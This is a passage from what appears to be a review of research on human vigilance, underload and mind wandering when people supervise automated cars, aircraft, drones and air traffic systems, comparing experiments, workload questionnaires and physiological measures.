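Lack of practice might explain some of the delay. The other two groups had just spent 10 or 30 minutes using the simulator's controls, whereas the supervisors had used them only in a three-minute practice drive and while approaching the van. But after the first 30 seconds the supervisors weaved less than the drivers who had faced the wind, so they weren't generally clumsy.

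Low engagement also doesn't fully explain the result. The supervisors rated themselves less engaged than the drivers who had faced the wind, but not significantly less than the normal drivers, who still braked faster than the supervisors. Everyone gave these ratings after meeting the van, which may have hidden a difference.

### Watching for hazards that the car might miss

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested drivers while the automation was still on, having them supervise a simulated car for 40 minutes and report hazards on the road. *Underload on the Road* lists 22 drivers and 15 hazards, or roughly one hazard every two and a half minutes. The drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions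 slowed. They rated the job as demanding and stressful, and had difficulty staying engaged.

If watching is hard work, making it harder should lead people to miss more. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) describes how the three researchers tested this with 60 drivers. They made supervising more demanding by having vehicles appear more often or in less predictable places, and drivers detected hazards less well. Performance again declined over 40 minutes, by as much as 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today (2019).

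Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, conclude from this result that overload is probably why detection declines in partially automated cars. In their own experiment, 117 people watched a 45-minute video of a drive and looked for oncoming cars that crossed the centre line. Detection fell and responses slowed, though general-knowledge questions during the drive reduced the decline.

Greenlee's 2019 result does not rule out underload. All the drivers had a stream of vehicles to judge, so the experiment compared a fairly busy monitoring task with a busier one. The result matches older laboratory work in which people detected more signals when routine events came slowly, but it provides little evidence about supervising a car on an empty road.

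The same researchers later produced contrary evidence. For *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), they had people watch for hazards for 40 minutes, either in an automated car or while driving by hand. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), both groups detected fewer hazards as time passed, but only those supervising the automated car became less able to tell hazards from harmless events and more inclined to raise false alarms.

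The extra false alarms suggest that the supervisors had not simply become more reluctant to report hazards as they learned how rare hazards were. The manual drivers' sensitivity and tendency to raise false alarms both reportedly held steady. This can't be exactly right, because their detection rate would then have held steady too. Their sensitivity probably fell by too little to be statistically significant.

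The manual drivers deteriorated less than the supervising drivers, even though driving by hand is usually more work. If overload alone caused the decline, they should have deteriorated more. The result is some of the best evidence from driving that taking work away can harm monitoring, because both groups were looking for the same hazards. Other kinds of extra work might not help, though. Steering makes drivers look at the road, where the hazards are, whereas the tracking and fuel tasks in the laboratory experiments drew people's eyes away from the gauges.

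### Why some supervisors find it easy and others find it hard

Saxby's supervisors reported a low workload and Greenlee's a high one, but both performed badly. Much of the difference in workload probably comes from what they had to watch. Saxby's supervisors were waiting for two symbols to change, which never happened, so they could think about something else for several minutes without consequence. Greenlee's drivers had to keep judging other vehicles and could miss a hazard if they looked away. Like the students who inspected electronic parts in Grier's experiment, they had little to do with their hands but a lot to check.

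The experiments also tested different abilities, and a supervisor could be good at one and bad at the other. Saxby mainly measured how quickly people reacted to an obvious emergency, a van pulling out in front of the car. Greenlee measured whether people noticed hazards at all.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* suggests that underload theories describe passive fatigue and overload theories describe active fatigue, which could reconcile the two results. This explanation fits Saxby's supervisors but not Greenlee's. Greenlee's supervisors found the work demanding, even though they were passive by Desmond and Hancock's definition because they made no continual adjustments to the controls. The definition depends on how much a person physically does, so it doesn't distinguish someone watching intently from someone who has stopped watching.

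This matters because ordinary drivers can choose how hard to watch. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of a highly capable automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, far less often than Greenlee's drivers met a hazard. A driver who trusts the car therefore has little reason to watch as carefully as they did. Workload probably also depends on the traffic and on how used to the automation the driver is, the two influences that Stapel, Mullakkal Babu and Happee (2019) studied.

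A driver's low workload, like that of operators at a quiet display, may partly reflect poor monitoring. In Saxby's study, drivers who supervised the automation reported no more task avoidance than those who drove normally, which suggests that they hadn't deliberately given up. But people may not notice that they have begun to watch less carefully.

### Signs of fatigue without slower reactions

Some experiments have found that supervisors become tired or distracted, but have not found that they react more slowly. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), Körber and colleagues had 20 people supervise a simulated car on a six-lane motorway for 42.5 minutes. The participants' pupils and blinking changed and their minds wandered more, but their reaction times did not change significantly.

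Later papers have overstated this result. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes a general trend towards slower reactions. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) cites the experiment as showing that vigilance declined progressively. Körber's experiment had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest slowing, but it is not evidence that reactions slowed.

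Solís-Marcos and colleagues tested whether attention drops before people have had time to tire. Twenty participants drove for five or six minutes at a time, with or without automation, and pressed a button when they heard an occasional high tone. With the automation on, they rated the task as less demanding, and their brains responded less strongly to the tones. If capacity were fixed and fully used, easier driving should have produced a stronger response. The weaker response therefore supports the theory of shrinking capacity (MART), and it is better evidence than Young and Stanton's attention ratio because it does not depend on how long people choose to look at something. But low arousal or effort could also explain it, and the study did not test supervising on its own.

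Scanlon and colleagues recorded brain activity in 28 people who each spent an hour supervising a simulated car and an hour driving it by hand. While supervising, participants had their eyes closed more of the time than while driving, and showed more alpha and theta activity, brain rhythms that tend to increase with mental fatigue. They also showed more beta activity, which the researchers associate with the effort of staying vigilant. Participants may have been both more tired and working harder to stay alert when supervising, so the recordings don't show whether supervising is too easy or too hard. They also don't show how many failures these people would have missed.

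Some experiments find no difference between supervisors and manual drivers even when there is a real event to respond to. In one that de Winter and colleagues describe, 41 of 50 supervisors changed lane before reaching a traffic cone, compared with 42 of 50 manual drivers. But their review found considerable evidence overall that drivers of automated cars respond late and have more collisions and near-collisions, particularly when a failure comes without warning.

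An early experiment by Young suggests that expecting a failure may matter more than workload. The automation failed without an obvious warning just as the car in front began to brake. When it had been controlling only speed, 27 of 44 drivers responded. When it had also been controlling steering, 25 did, even though average workload was 23% rather than 52%. Experience made a much larger difference, as only 16 of the 44 responded to their first failure but 36 responded to their second. People who supervise reliable cars are nearly always like the drivers who had not yet met a failure.

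### From the simulator to the road

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, questioned whether vigilance research applies to driving. They listed 18 features of classic vigilance tasks, such as rare signals among frequent non-signal events, and looked for them in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving. On average, tasks of normal driving had 36% of the features, compared with 64% for artificial tasks that experimenters had added to the driving.

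The mismatch may be smaller than the figure of 36% suggests. The publications did not give enough information to judge another 46% of the features, so only 18% were clearly absent. Cabrall and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence that researchers often fail to describe what drivers must detect, and how often, than that driving is unlike a vigilance task. Their criticism is still relevant to Greenlee's experiments, which resemble Mackworth's clock more closely than most motorway journeys do.

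Cabrall and colleagues also found that other traffic was present in 91% of the road tasks but only 48% of the simulator tasks, and that experimenters more often told people in simulators to keep to a fixed speed or lane position. An empty simulated road may exaggerate how little a supervisor has to do. A simulator also removes the danger, which is probably a strong reason to stay alert in a real car.

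In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (2024), Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had participants drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on the road, with and without partial automation, while doing a simple detection task. Over eight successive periods, their responses slowed more when the automation was on. This agrees with Greenlee's comparison and makes it less likely that simulators alone explain the greater decline under automation. But the task measured how fast people responded to a test signal, not whether they noticed a failure of the car.

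Drivers responded most slowly in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attribute this to the design of its displays and controls. All four cars took over both speed and steering, so the difference between them suggests that response times depend on a car's interface as well as on how much work the car removes.

De Winter and colleagues describe an older test-track experiment by Omae and colleagues that involved a real steering failure. Thirty people rode in an automated car after hearing that its steering might fail and that they would have to intervene. Some read or used their phones, and eight fell asleep. When the steering wheel suddenly turned at low speed, the median response time was about one second, but some people took more than five, especially if the failure came after an hour. These few very slow drivers are the most likely to crash, and an average would not show them. Afterwards,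 23 of the 30 said they would not want an automated car if they had to supervise it.

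## Measuring underload with questionnaires, body signals and spare capacity

Researchers developed most workload measures to detect overload, and the readings are harder to interpret when a person has little to do. Low demand, sleepiness and relaxation can all produce the same readings. A person struggling to stay attentive to a dull display may even appear busy.

### What people report

After a task, people rate it on the six scales of the NASA-TLX. Each scale has 21 steps, which researchers often convert to a score from 0 to 100. The simplest way to score the questionnaire is to average the six ratings. In the original method, people also go through the 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from zero to five, becomes its weight:

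weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

These invented ratings show what an average of the six scales can hide:

| Scale | Monitor who keeps watching | Monitor who has stopped watching | Person doing the job by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Time pressure | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Poor performance | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Effort | 80 | 15 | 45 |
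| Frustration | 85 | 15 | 30 |
| Average | 37.5 | 15 | 37.5 |

A monitor who keeps watching finds the task undemanding but has to try hard to stay attentive, and resents it. Their average rating is the same as that of a person doing the task by hand, so anyone who looked only at averages would conclude that automation had made no difference. A monitor who has stopped watching appears to have the most comfortable job of the three.

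Weighting doesn't solve the problem. If the attentive monitor weights effort 5, frustration 4, mental demand 3, performance 2 and time pressure 1, the score is 57. If the monitor instead weights effort 2, frustration 1, mental demand 5, performance 4 and time pressure 3, the same ratings give a score of 32.

Measured ratings of mental demand and frustration can also follow different patterns. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) had 48 people spend an hour in a driving simulator, on either a varied route or a straight, featureless highway. Half drove by hand and half supervised an automated car. Mental demand averaged 2.0 out of 10 on the highway and 5.0 on the varied route, while frustration rose during the hour on both routes. Automation had no significant effect on either rating.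 Participants had to pull over every ten minutes to fill in the questionnaire, which interrupted the monotony that the researchers wanted to study.

None of the six scales measures having too little to do, so a very low score could reflect either a comfortable workload or a dangerously light one. Such ratings also suffer from recall bias and vary widely from person to person, according to *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, a study of air traffic control.

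The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire comes closer to measuring a monitor's state of mind. It covers task engagement, distress (tension, low mood and lack of confidence) and worry (preoccupation with oneself and intrusive thoughts). People complete it before and after a task, so researchers can measure the change. When Scanlon and colleagues used the 24-item short form in their simulator experiment, engagement fell from 3.6 out of 5 to 3.0 after an hour of supervising and to 3.2 after an hour of driving by hand. The difference between 3.0 and 3.2 was not significant, and distress rose by about the same amount after both drives, so the scores reflected the long, dull hour but did not distinguish supervising from driving.

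Sleepy people also report little energy and poor concentration, so low engagement does not rule out sleepiness. One engagement item is about mind wandering, so low engagement is not independent evidence of why someone's mind wandered. *Underload on the Road* raises the concern that answering the questions before a drive may make people more aware of their own state during it.

State boredom scales measure how bored a person is at the moment, not how easily they get bored in general. The best known, the Multidimensional State Boredom Scale, has 29 items covering disengagement, inattention, a sense that time is dragging, agitation and sluggishness. As with the NASA-TLX, a restless monitor and a lethargic one can get the same total, so the scores for each part are more informative. People can be bored and still catch failures, so even a high score on every part would show only that the monitor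 is unhappy with the task.

### Testing how much capacity is left

Unlike questionnaires, which describe a watch after it has ended, probe tasks measure people during it. In the detection-response task, which became an international standard in 2015, a light, tone or vibration occurs every three to five seconds, and the person responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. The presses should be slower and less reliable when the main task leaves less spare capacity. Young and Stanton's attention ratio was another attempt to measure spare capacity with an added task.

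This reasoning works when people are busy. An underloaded monitor should have spare capacity and respond quickly, but one who is drowsy or lost in thought responds slowly, just as an overloaded monitor does. Response times alone therefore cannot distinguish underload from overload. Biondi (2024) gives an example in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*. His team found slower responses in partially automated cars and took them as a sign of low workload and low vigilance. Other researchers found the same slowing but took it as a sign of high workload, because drivers had to watch both the car and the road.

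The slowing does not always appear, either. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested 71 people on the road in four partially automated cars. They found no difference between automated and manual driving in response time, heart rate or heart rate variability.

A probe also changes the job by giving a steady task to someone who might otherwise have nothing to do. One signal every four seconds comes to 900 an hour. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, call the probe's effect on the driver's performance the method's biggest disadvantage. Biondi considers the interference minimal, particularly on real roads. That may be true for drivers who are already busy, but even a light task could help to keep an idle monitor alert. *Underload on the Road* suggests that the probe may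 have prevented a decline in this way when people had to tell two kinds of signal apart, since their responses did not reliably slow during automated drives.

Less frequent probes disturb the monitor less but produce fewer measurements. Zhang and colleagues left 20 to 100 seconds between signals, which gave only about ten responses in each ten-minute period. Between 30 and 40 minutes into the session, people supervising the automated car took longer to respond than those driving by hand (1.77 seconds compared with 1.41). They were also slower in the last ten minutes, but not significantly slower in the ten minutes between. Both groups responded by braking, and the manual drivers were already using the pedals, so part of the difference may be unrelated to attention.

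The psychomotor vigilance task avoids this interference because people do it separately from monitoring, before or after work. They respond to signals that come 2 to 10 seconds apart, usually for ten minutes. The task is very sensitive to lost sleep, so it is useful for checking whether a monitor was already sleepy before starting work. But a monitor has to stop monitoring to take it, and the change of task may wake the person up.

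### What the body shows

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers measure the signal's power in frequency bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). Alpha power often rises during long, quiet monitoring, but it also rises when people relax, close their eyes or become drowsy. It also changes when people focus on one thing and suppress others, which they must do to monitor attentively. Alpha power therefore cannot identify underload by itself. *Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices* found an overall rise in alpha during a fully automated drive and suggested that some participants had become either passively fatigued or drowsy.

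Theta is also hard to interpret, because both fatigue and mental effort can increase it. Scanlon and colleagues interpreted the extra theta in people supervising a car as a sign of fatigue. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* predicts the opposite pattern, with more theta at the front of the head when people drive by hand, because active control requires them to keep updating their expectations and correcting errors.

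In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA combined the three bands into an engagement index:

engagement index = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The index, beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power, was meant for a system that would give a task back to the operator when engagement fell and automate it again when engagement rose. If beta is 10 units, alpha 12 and theta 8, the index is 0.5. If alpha then rises to 22 and theta to 18 while beta stays the same, the index drops to 0.25. Sleepiness and relaxation would lower the index in the same way as underload. Scanlon's participants had more power in all three bands when they supervised, and the index would miss such a change if each band increased by the same proportion.

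Heart rate usually falls as people become less aroused, while the variation in time between heartbeats tends to grow. A common measure of this variation, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds differ by 40, 30 and 40, which gives an RMSSD of about 37 milliseconds. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* cites studies in which heart rate fell during a three-hour drive, in drowsy drivers and pilots, and when a Tesla drove itself on a freeway. A low heart rate can therefore indicate sleepiness or relaxation as well as underload. *Underload on the Road* notes that studies outside automated driving have linked mind wandering to a higher heart rate, so heart rate might distinguish a monitor who is alert but daydreaming from one who is becoming less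 aroused. Researchers still need to test this in people supervising automation.

Long blinks and drooping eyelids are better evidence of sleepiness than of underload, although people also blink more when their minds wander. Someone who is wide awake but daydreaming may keep their eyes open and still miss a failure. Pupil size reflects both arousal and effort, so a small pupil could mean sleepiness, relaxation or an easy task. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, which is a serious problem when measuring them in a car or cockpit.

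Near-infrared imaging shines light through the scalp and skull and measures how much the blood absorbs. This shows changes in oxygen near the surface of the brain, where oxygen increases in tissue that is working harder. As with blood flow, a low reading doesn't show whether the person is relaxed, sleepy or not trying. The oxygen signal can also lag behind performance, as it may have done in the 12-minute task that Warm's group used.

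### Recent attempts with drivers, pilots and controllers

Researchers have tried to resolve these ambiguities by training computer models to recognise a person's state from one or more signals. A model's accuracy depends on what researchers treat as the true state, and they rarely have direct evidence that a person was underloaded.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a level of alpha power that would identify passive fatigue. Their best cut-off caught 90% of the fatigued cases (sensitivity) and correctly classed 70% of the others as not fatigued (specificity). But they counted everyone supervising the automated car on the dull highway as fatigued and everyone driving by hand there as awake, so the cut-off separates supervising from driving. They also chose and tested it on the same data, using only the two ten-minute periods in which alpha had differed between the groups, so it would probably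 do worse with new people.

Even if these figures are accurate, an alarm based on them would be poor. If a monitor is underloaded for 10 minutes out of every 100, the alarm would detect 9 of those minutes but also go off during 27 of the other 90, so three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

*Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* describes an EEG model that distinguished low, normal and high workload with 86% accuracy in ten people. The workload labels were based on what each simulated flight was supposed to produce. A pilot who worked hard at an easy flight would therefore be labelled as having low workload, and detecting the effort would count as an error.

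Two 2026 studies and a review come closer to real work. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and another six on a real track closed to other trains. The drivers drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a demanding memory task and then drove for another 15 minutes. The researchers expected them to be fatigued on the second drive and checked this with sleepiness ratings on a nine-point scale. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the track.

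None of the before-and-after differences, including those in sleepiness, was statistically significant. Heart rate variability rose and breathing slowed slightly in both settings, as Bosch and colleagues had predicted, but EEG and blinks did not change as expected, and the drivers reacted faster on the second drive. Bosch and colleagues did not build a model to classify the drivers' state, so they report no accuracy figure, but they recommend heart rate variability and breathing as the most promising signals. Both are reasonable to test further, though the drivers might also have grown calmer because they had been sitting for an hour and had got used to the experiment. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that the memory task caused fatigue from too much work rather than too little, and on the real track the drivers controlled the train by hand. Vibration and connection problems also caused data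 loss, leaving usable blink measurements from only three of the six drivers on the real track.

Air traffic control studies have reported higher figures. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies, 20 of which built models to recognise states such as fatigue, workload or vigilance. Reported accuracy ranged from 64% to 100%. The most accurate model, at 98.6 to 100%, was tested on the same 41 people who had supplied its training data. The least accurate, at 64% where guessing would score 50%, was tested on new people doing a different task. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a model in a real control room would face conditions more like those in the lower-scoring study. None of the models had been tested in live operations. The studies also defined a person's true state differently, and the review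 concludes that current systems do not reliably tell underload from overload.

In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, the same researchers then tested a wristband on 38 working controllers and 13 trainees. They combined heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing, blood oxygen and the device's own stress score into one index. They compared readings from before and after a shift or simulator session, so the state they tried to detect was "after work". The index moved in the expected direction in 68% to 80% of people. The average change was significant among the trainees but not among the working controllers (p = 0.084).

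The risk index was expected to fall as arousal dropped. The researchers designed it so that a higher score means more strain, so a supervisor who took its name literally would think a controller drifting into underload was becoming safer. Aich and colleagues say underload is only one possible explanation for the fall, along with the body's daily rhythm, growing used to the measurements, and relief that the shift is ending.

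### Why there is no accepted threshold

A useful threshold for underload would be the reading below which people begin to miss failures they would otherwise have caught. To find it, researchers would need the same kind of experiment as a proper test of the inverted U, with enough staged failures to show where detection drops. They would then have to confirm the threshold with different people and a different task. The cut-offs and models described above separate automated from manual driving, easy from hard flights, or before from after, so they don't show the level of workload at which detection begins to suffer.

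Existing results suggest that there may not be a single workload rating that marks underload. In Young's early experiment, drivers responded to the failure about equally often at two very different levels of rated workload, while Greenlee's drivers gave high ratings and still missed hazards. A threshold based on rated workload could have wrongly flagged the lower level in Young's experiment and overlooked Greenlee's drivers.

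People's normal body signals also differ, so each person would need a personal baseline. Aich and colleagues found that heart and eye measures did not change in a consistent enough direction to support an alarm without one. Young observes that researchers broadly agree on the main ways to measure mental workload but not on what it is, which makes it hard to agree on when there is too little of it.

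Information about the situation may help more than another sensor. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, predicted vigilance best by combining several body signals with facts about the person and the setting, which in the healthcare studies included sleep. If an operator slept badly, a low heart rate is more likely to come from sleepiness than it would be in someone well rested, though the poor sleep doesn't prove it.

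### When the measures disagree

In an experiment by Scanlon and colleagues, different measures gave conflicting results. People rated supervising as less work than driving by hand (7.0 out of 20 compared with 8.2). When they supervised, their brain activity suggested more fatigue, and their eyes were closed for roughly three times as long. But they did not rate themselves significantly sleepier, and in both conditions they correctly judged about 99% of the parked cars they had to check for hazards. The researchers concluded that supervising causes more fatigue and lower vigilance. The evidence for fatigue is reasonable, but the accuracy scores don't show that it made people worse at finding hazards. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

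Performance can also differ when workload ratings do not. *Underload on the Road* describes an experiment with 184 drivers in which workload ratings were similar with and without automation, but drivers using automation reacted more slowly to an emergency and reported less engagement. The review treats this as a decline in vigilance that the workload ratings did not reflect. It makes sense to give priority to the reaction times because they are the most relevant to safety, but they don't show that too little work caused the slower reactions.

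Workload measures sometimes disagree because they measure different things. According to *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Stapel's study of drivers found that actively monitoring the automation increased an objective measure of workload, while drivers who were used to automation felt they had less to do. Both results can be correct if practised drivers no longer notice the effort of watching, or if they assume that having less to do means there is less to watch for.

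*Underload on the Road* recommends using several measures together, both during and after a drive. This makes a study less likely to miss a real effect but more likely to find a false one. If a researcher takes seven independent measures and automation affects none of them, there is a 30% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the usual 5% level. Biondi advises researchers to look for evidence that could refute their preferred explanation as well as support it. For underload, they could predict in advance that well-rested people will miss more failures when demand is low, without becoming sleepier, and will catch more when demand rises. If sleepiness ratings rise along with the misses, or if extra demand doesn't help, underload becomes a much less convincing explanation.

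## Asking monitors what they are thinking about

A monitor who is daydreaming and one who is half asleep can respond equally slowly to a test signal, so researchers also ask people what is on their minds. In thought sampling, an experimenter interrupts people at intervals, often about every two minutes, to ask what they were thinking about just before the interruption (a "thought probe"). Researchers can also have people report lapses of attention when they notice them, but this leaves out any they don't notice.

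Mind wandering can be deliberate or unintended. A monitor may decide that nothing will happen for a few minutes and start planning a holiday, or may realise that they have been thinking about the holiday for some time. Someone who daydreams deliberately can choose a quiet moment. Amos-Oluwole et al. (2019) proposed that having to respond often reduces deliberate but not unintended mind wandering. If so, making monitors respond more often would do little to prevent unintended lapses.

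Many studies allow only two answers, on task or off task. Godwin et al. (2023) regard this as a limitation because attention has more than two states. For example, a pilot planning the landing isn't thinking about the instruments but is still attending to the flight.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator towards New York, crossing two points on the route at set altitudes. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task in hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated, such as dinner. The automation always steered. The pilots could also let it manage the descent, or work out for themselves when to descend and then enter each altitude and speed.

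| Situation at the time of the probe | Answers | Task in hand | Flight in general | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot managing the descent | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Meeting the altitude target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Missing the altitude target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Nobody operating the automation | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |
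| Someone operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as designers hope they will. They did not report more unrelated thoughts. However, only 24 answers came from the less automated descents, the pilots chose the level of automation themselves, and even the lower level automated much of the work.

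Pilots' minds wandered mainly when the flight was going well and nobody was operating the automation, probably because pilots who were succeeding had time to daydream. The study did not test how well the pilots knew what the aircraft was doing, because Casner and Schooler worried that such questions would reveal the study's purpose. They doubted that automation had made the pilots more aware, since those who were doing well reported many more unrelated thoughts but only slightly more thoughts about the wider flight.

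Casner and Schooler's next study, *Vigilance impossible* (2015), measured monitoring directly. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and the monitoring pilot must call out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude. Sixteen pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, monitored three simulated flight segments of about 16 minutes each. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made every callout. They reported unrelated thoughts at 36% of the probes.

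Having other tasks to do reduced pilots' mind wandering but made their monitoring worse. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 10% of probes when they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 43% when they were only monitoring. But they made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were busy, and 82% of the others. If mind wandering were the main cause of missed callouts, they should have missed fewer when they were busy.

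The monitoring pilots' minds wandered at roughly a third of probes, whether their colleague was flying by hand or using the automation. A pilot's role seemed to matter more than whether the automation was on. When it was on, pilots in charge of flying reported unrelated thoughts at 21% of probes and monitoring pilots at 41%, although both roles involved about equally little manual work. Casner and Schooler suggest that monitors feel less involved in the flight. The paper gives conflicting figures for monitors of automated flights, from 33% to 41%, so the real gap between the roles may be smaller.

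### Choosing a convenient moment

After the aircraft reaches an assigned altitude, the monitoring pilot may have a break before the next callout. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 43% of probes during these breaks, and at about 31% when a callout was coming up and daydreaming was more likely to matter.

Casner and Schooler took this as a sign that pilots had some control over their mind wandering. On the approach to the airport, 84% of the unrelated thoughts came during breaks. The pilots' timing was only slightly better than chance, because about 74% of the probes on the approach (81 of 110) also came during breaks.

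Pilots also have to monitor the automation between callouts, because they can predict when the next altitude callout will be due but not when the automation will fail. Daydreaming between callouts may therefore leave a pilot unprepared for a failure without affecting the callouts.

### Manual control, automation and reliability

*Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether automation itself makes minds wander. In two 45-minute sessions, 17 people guided a simulated drone past obstacles, once by choosing whether to turn left or right and once by watching an autopilot choose. They clicked to acknowledge each of the autopilot's manoeuvres, so both sessions involved about the same amount of manual activity. The autopilot made only one error, late in the session.

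Participants reported unrelated thoughts at 49% of probes. The rate did not change significantly under manual control, but it rose after about 20 minutes with the autopilot. Both sessions were equally long, so tiredness or boredom from their length can't fully explain this. Participants also rated the automated session as less work (4.9 out of 20, compared with 6.7 for the manual session). The results fit the idea that minds wander when automation leaves people with too little to decide, but participants may also have felt less in control, or learned that the autopilot worked without their help.

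A second experiment tested whether people's minds wander because they trust the machine. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that chose the wrong direction at either 7% or 40% of the obstacles. The participants trusted the worse autopilot less, but their minds wandered about as often. With both autopilots, they reported unrelated thoughts at an average of 30% of probes in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten.

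People's minds can therefore wander even when they know the automation is unreliable. Trust might still matter with automation more reliable than any tested here, since even the better autopilot failed about once every ten minutes. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

When people's minds wandered, their pupils were slightly smaller, by 0.15 mm in the first experiment and 0.18 mm in the second. In the second experiment, they also blinked more often. Gouraud and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that people were taking in less of what was on the screen, though drowsiness could also cause them. People also rated the task as less demanding when their minds wandered, which is further evidence that a low workload rating can reflect inattention.

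There is less evidence from driving. The review *Underload on the Road* reports that drivers' minds wander more in partially automated cars than when they drive by hand. However, the experiment it cites is Körber's, which its table lists as having no manual drive. That experiment therefore can't show that automation caused the mind wandering.

### Growth during a watch

Mind wandering usually becomes more frequent the longer people do a task. Zanesco, Denkova and Jha (2025) found this in *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance*, which pooled individual participants' answers from many experiments. The odds of being off task rose by about 0.3% a minute in an experiment on looking at pictures, nearly 3% in one on sustained attention and almost 10% in one on learning. At 3% a minute, someone whose mind wandered 30% of the time at the start would be off task about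 50% of the time after half an hour.

These experiments included lectures and learning tasks, so the increase in mind wandering is not specific to monitoring. It also does not always occur during monitoring. In *Vigilance impossible*, the pilots' minds wandered as much at the start of a flight as later on. *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* also reports mostly stable rates among people supervising automated drones, and suggests that they may have regained interest as the end of the session approached.

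Experience may explain why the pilots differed from the novices in the two autopilot experiments. Novices need time to learn how rarely they have to intervene, which airline pilots already know. If so, experienced operators' minds may wander from the start of even a short shift.

### Does mind wandering cause missed failures?

Mind wandering may cause monitors to miss failures, or the two may occur together because a monitor who has lost interest in the job both daydreams and looks at the display less often. Daydreaming may also fill time when nothing needs attention and do no harm.

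The pilots' callouts give only weak evidence that mind wandering caused the misses. Casner and Schooler linked 14 of the 35 missed callouts to mind wandering, six of which they also linked to other work. That is 40% of the misses, but pilots reported mind wandering at 36% of all probes, so some of the links could be coincidences.

Pilots' answers before a callout did not predict whether they would make it, although the probe may have reminded them that it was due. Their answers afterwards were related to whether they had made the callout, but in opposite directions in the two phases of flight. During arrivals, where one altitude follows another, pilots had made 91% of the preceding callouts when they reported on-task thoughts and 68% when they reported off-task thoughts. On the approach, where they often had a break after a callout, they had made 70% when they reported on-task thoughts and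 92% when they reported off-task thoughts.

The results from the arrivals are consistent with daydreaming causing missed callouts, and those from the approach are consistent with pilots waiting to daydream until they had made the callout. But pilots answered up to two minutes after a callout was due, so their answers can't show what they were thinking at that moment. Making a callout may also bring a pilot's mind back to the flight, so pilots who made one would report fewer unrelated thoughts afterwards even if daydreaming never caused a miss.

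Frequent mind wandering did not lead to many misses in the second autopilot experiment. Participants caught 92% of the more reliable autopilot's failures and 87% of the less reliable one's. An orange circle appeared when the drone was about to hit an obstacle, and participants had about 15 seconds to respond, so someone whose mind had wandered could often return to the task in time.

How long a failure stays visible therefore strongly affects whether a monitor misses it. Suppose that a monitor's mind wanders 40% of the time, for 20 seconds at a stretch, and that they notice nothing during these lapses. They miss a failure that is visible for 5 seconds if it begins in the first 15 seconds of a lapse, which happens 30% of the time (40% × 15/20). If the failure is visible for 15 seconds, they miss it only 10% of the time (40% × 5/20). There is little evidence on how long real lapses last, so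 we can't predict how many failures a monitor will miss from the rate of mind wandering alone.

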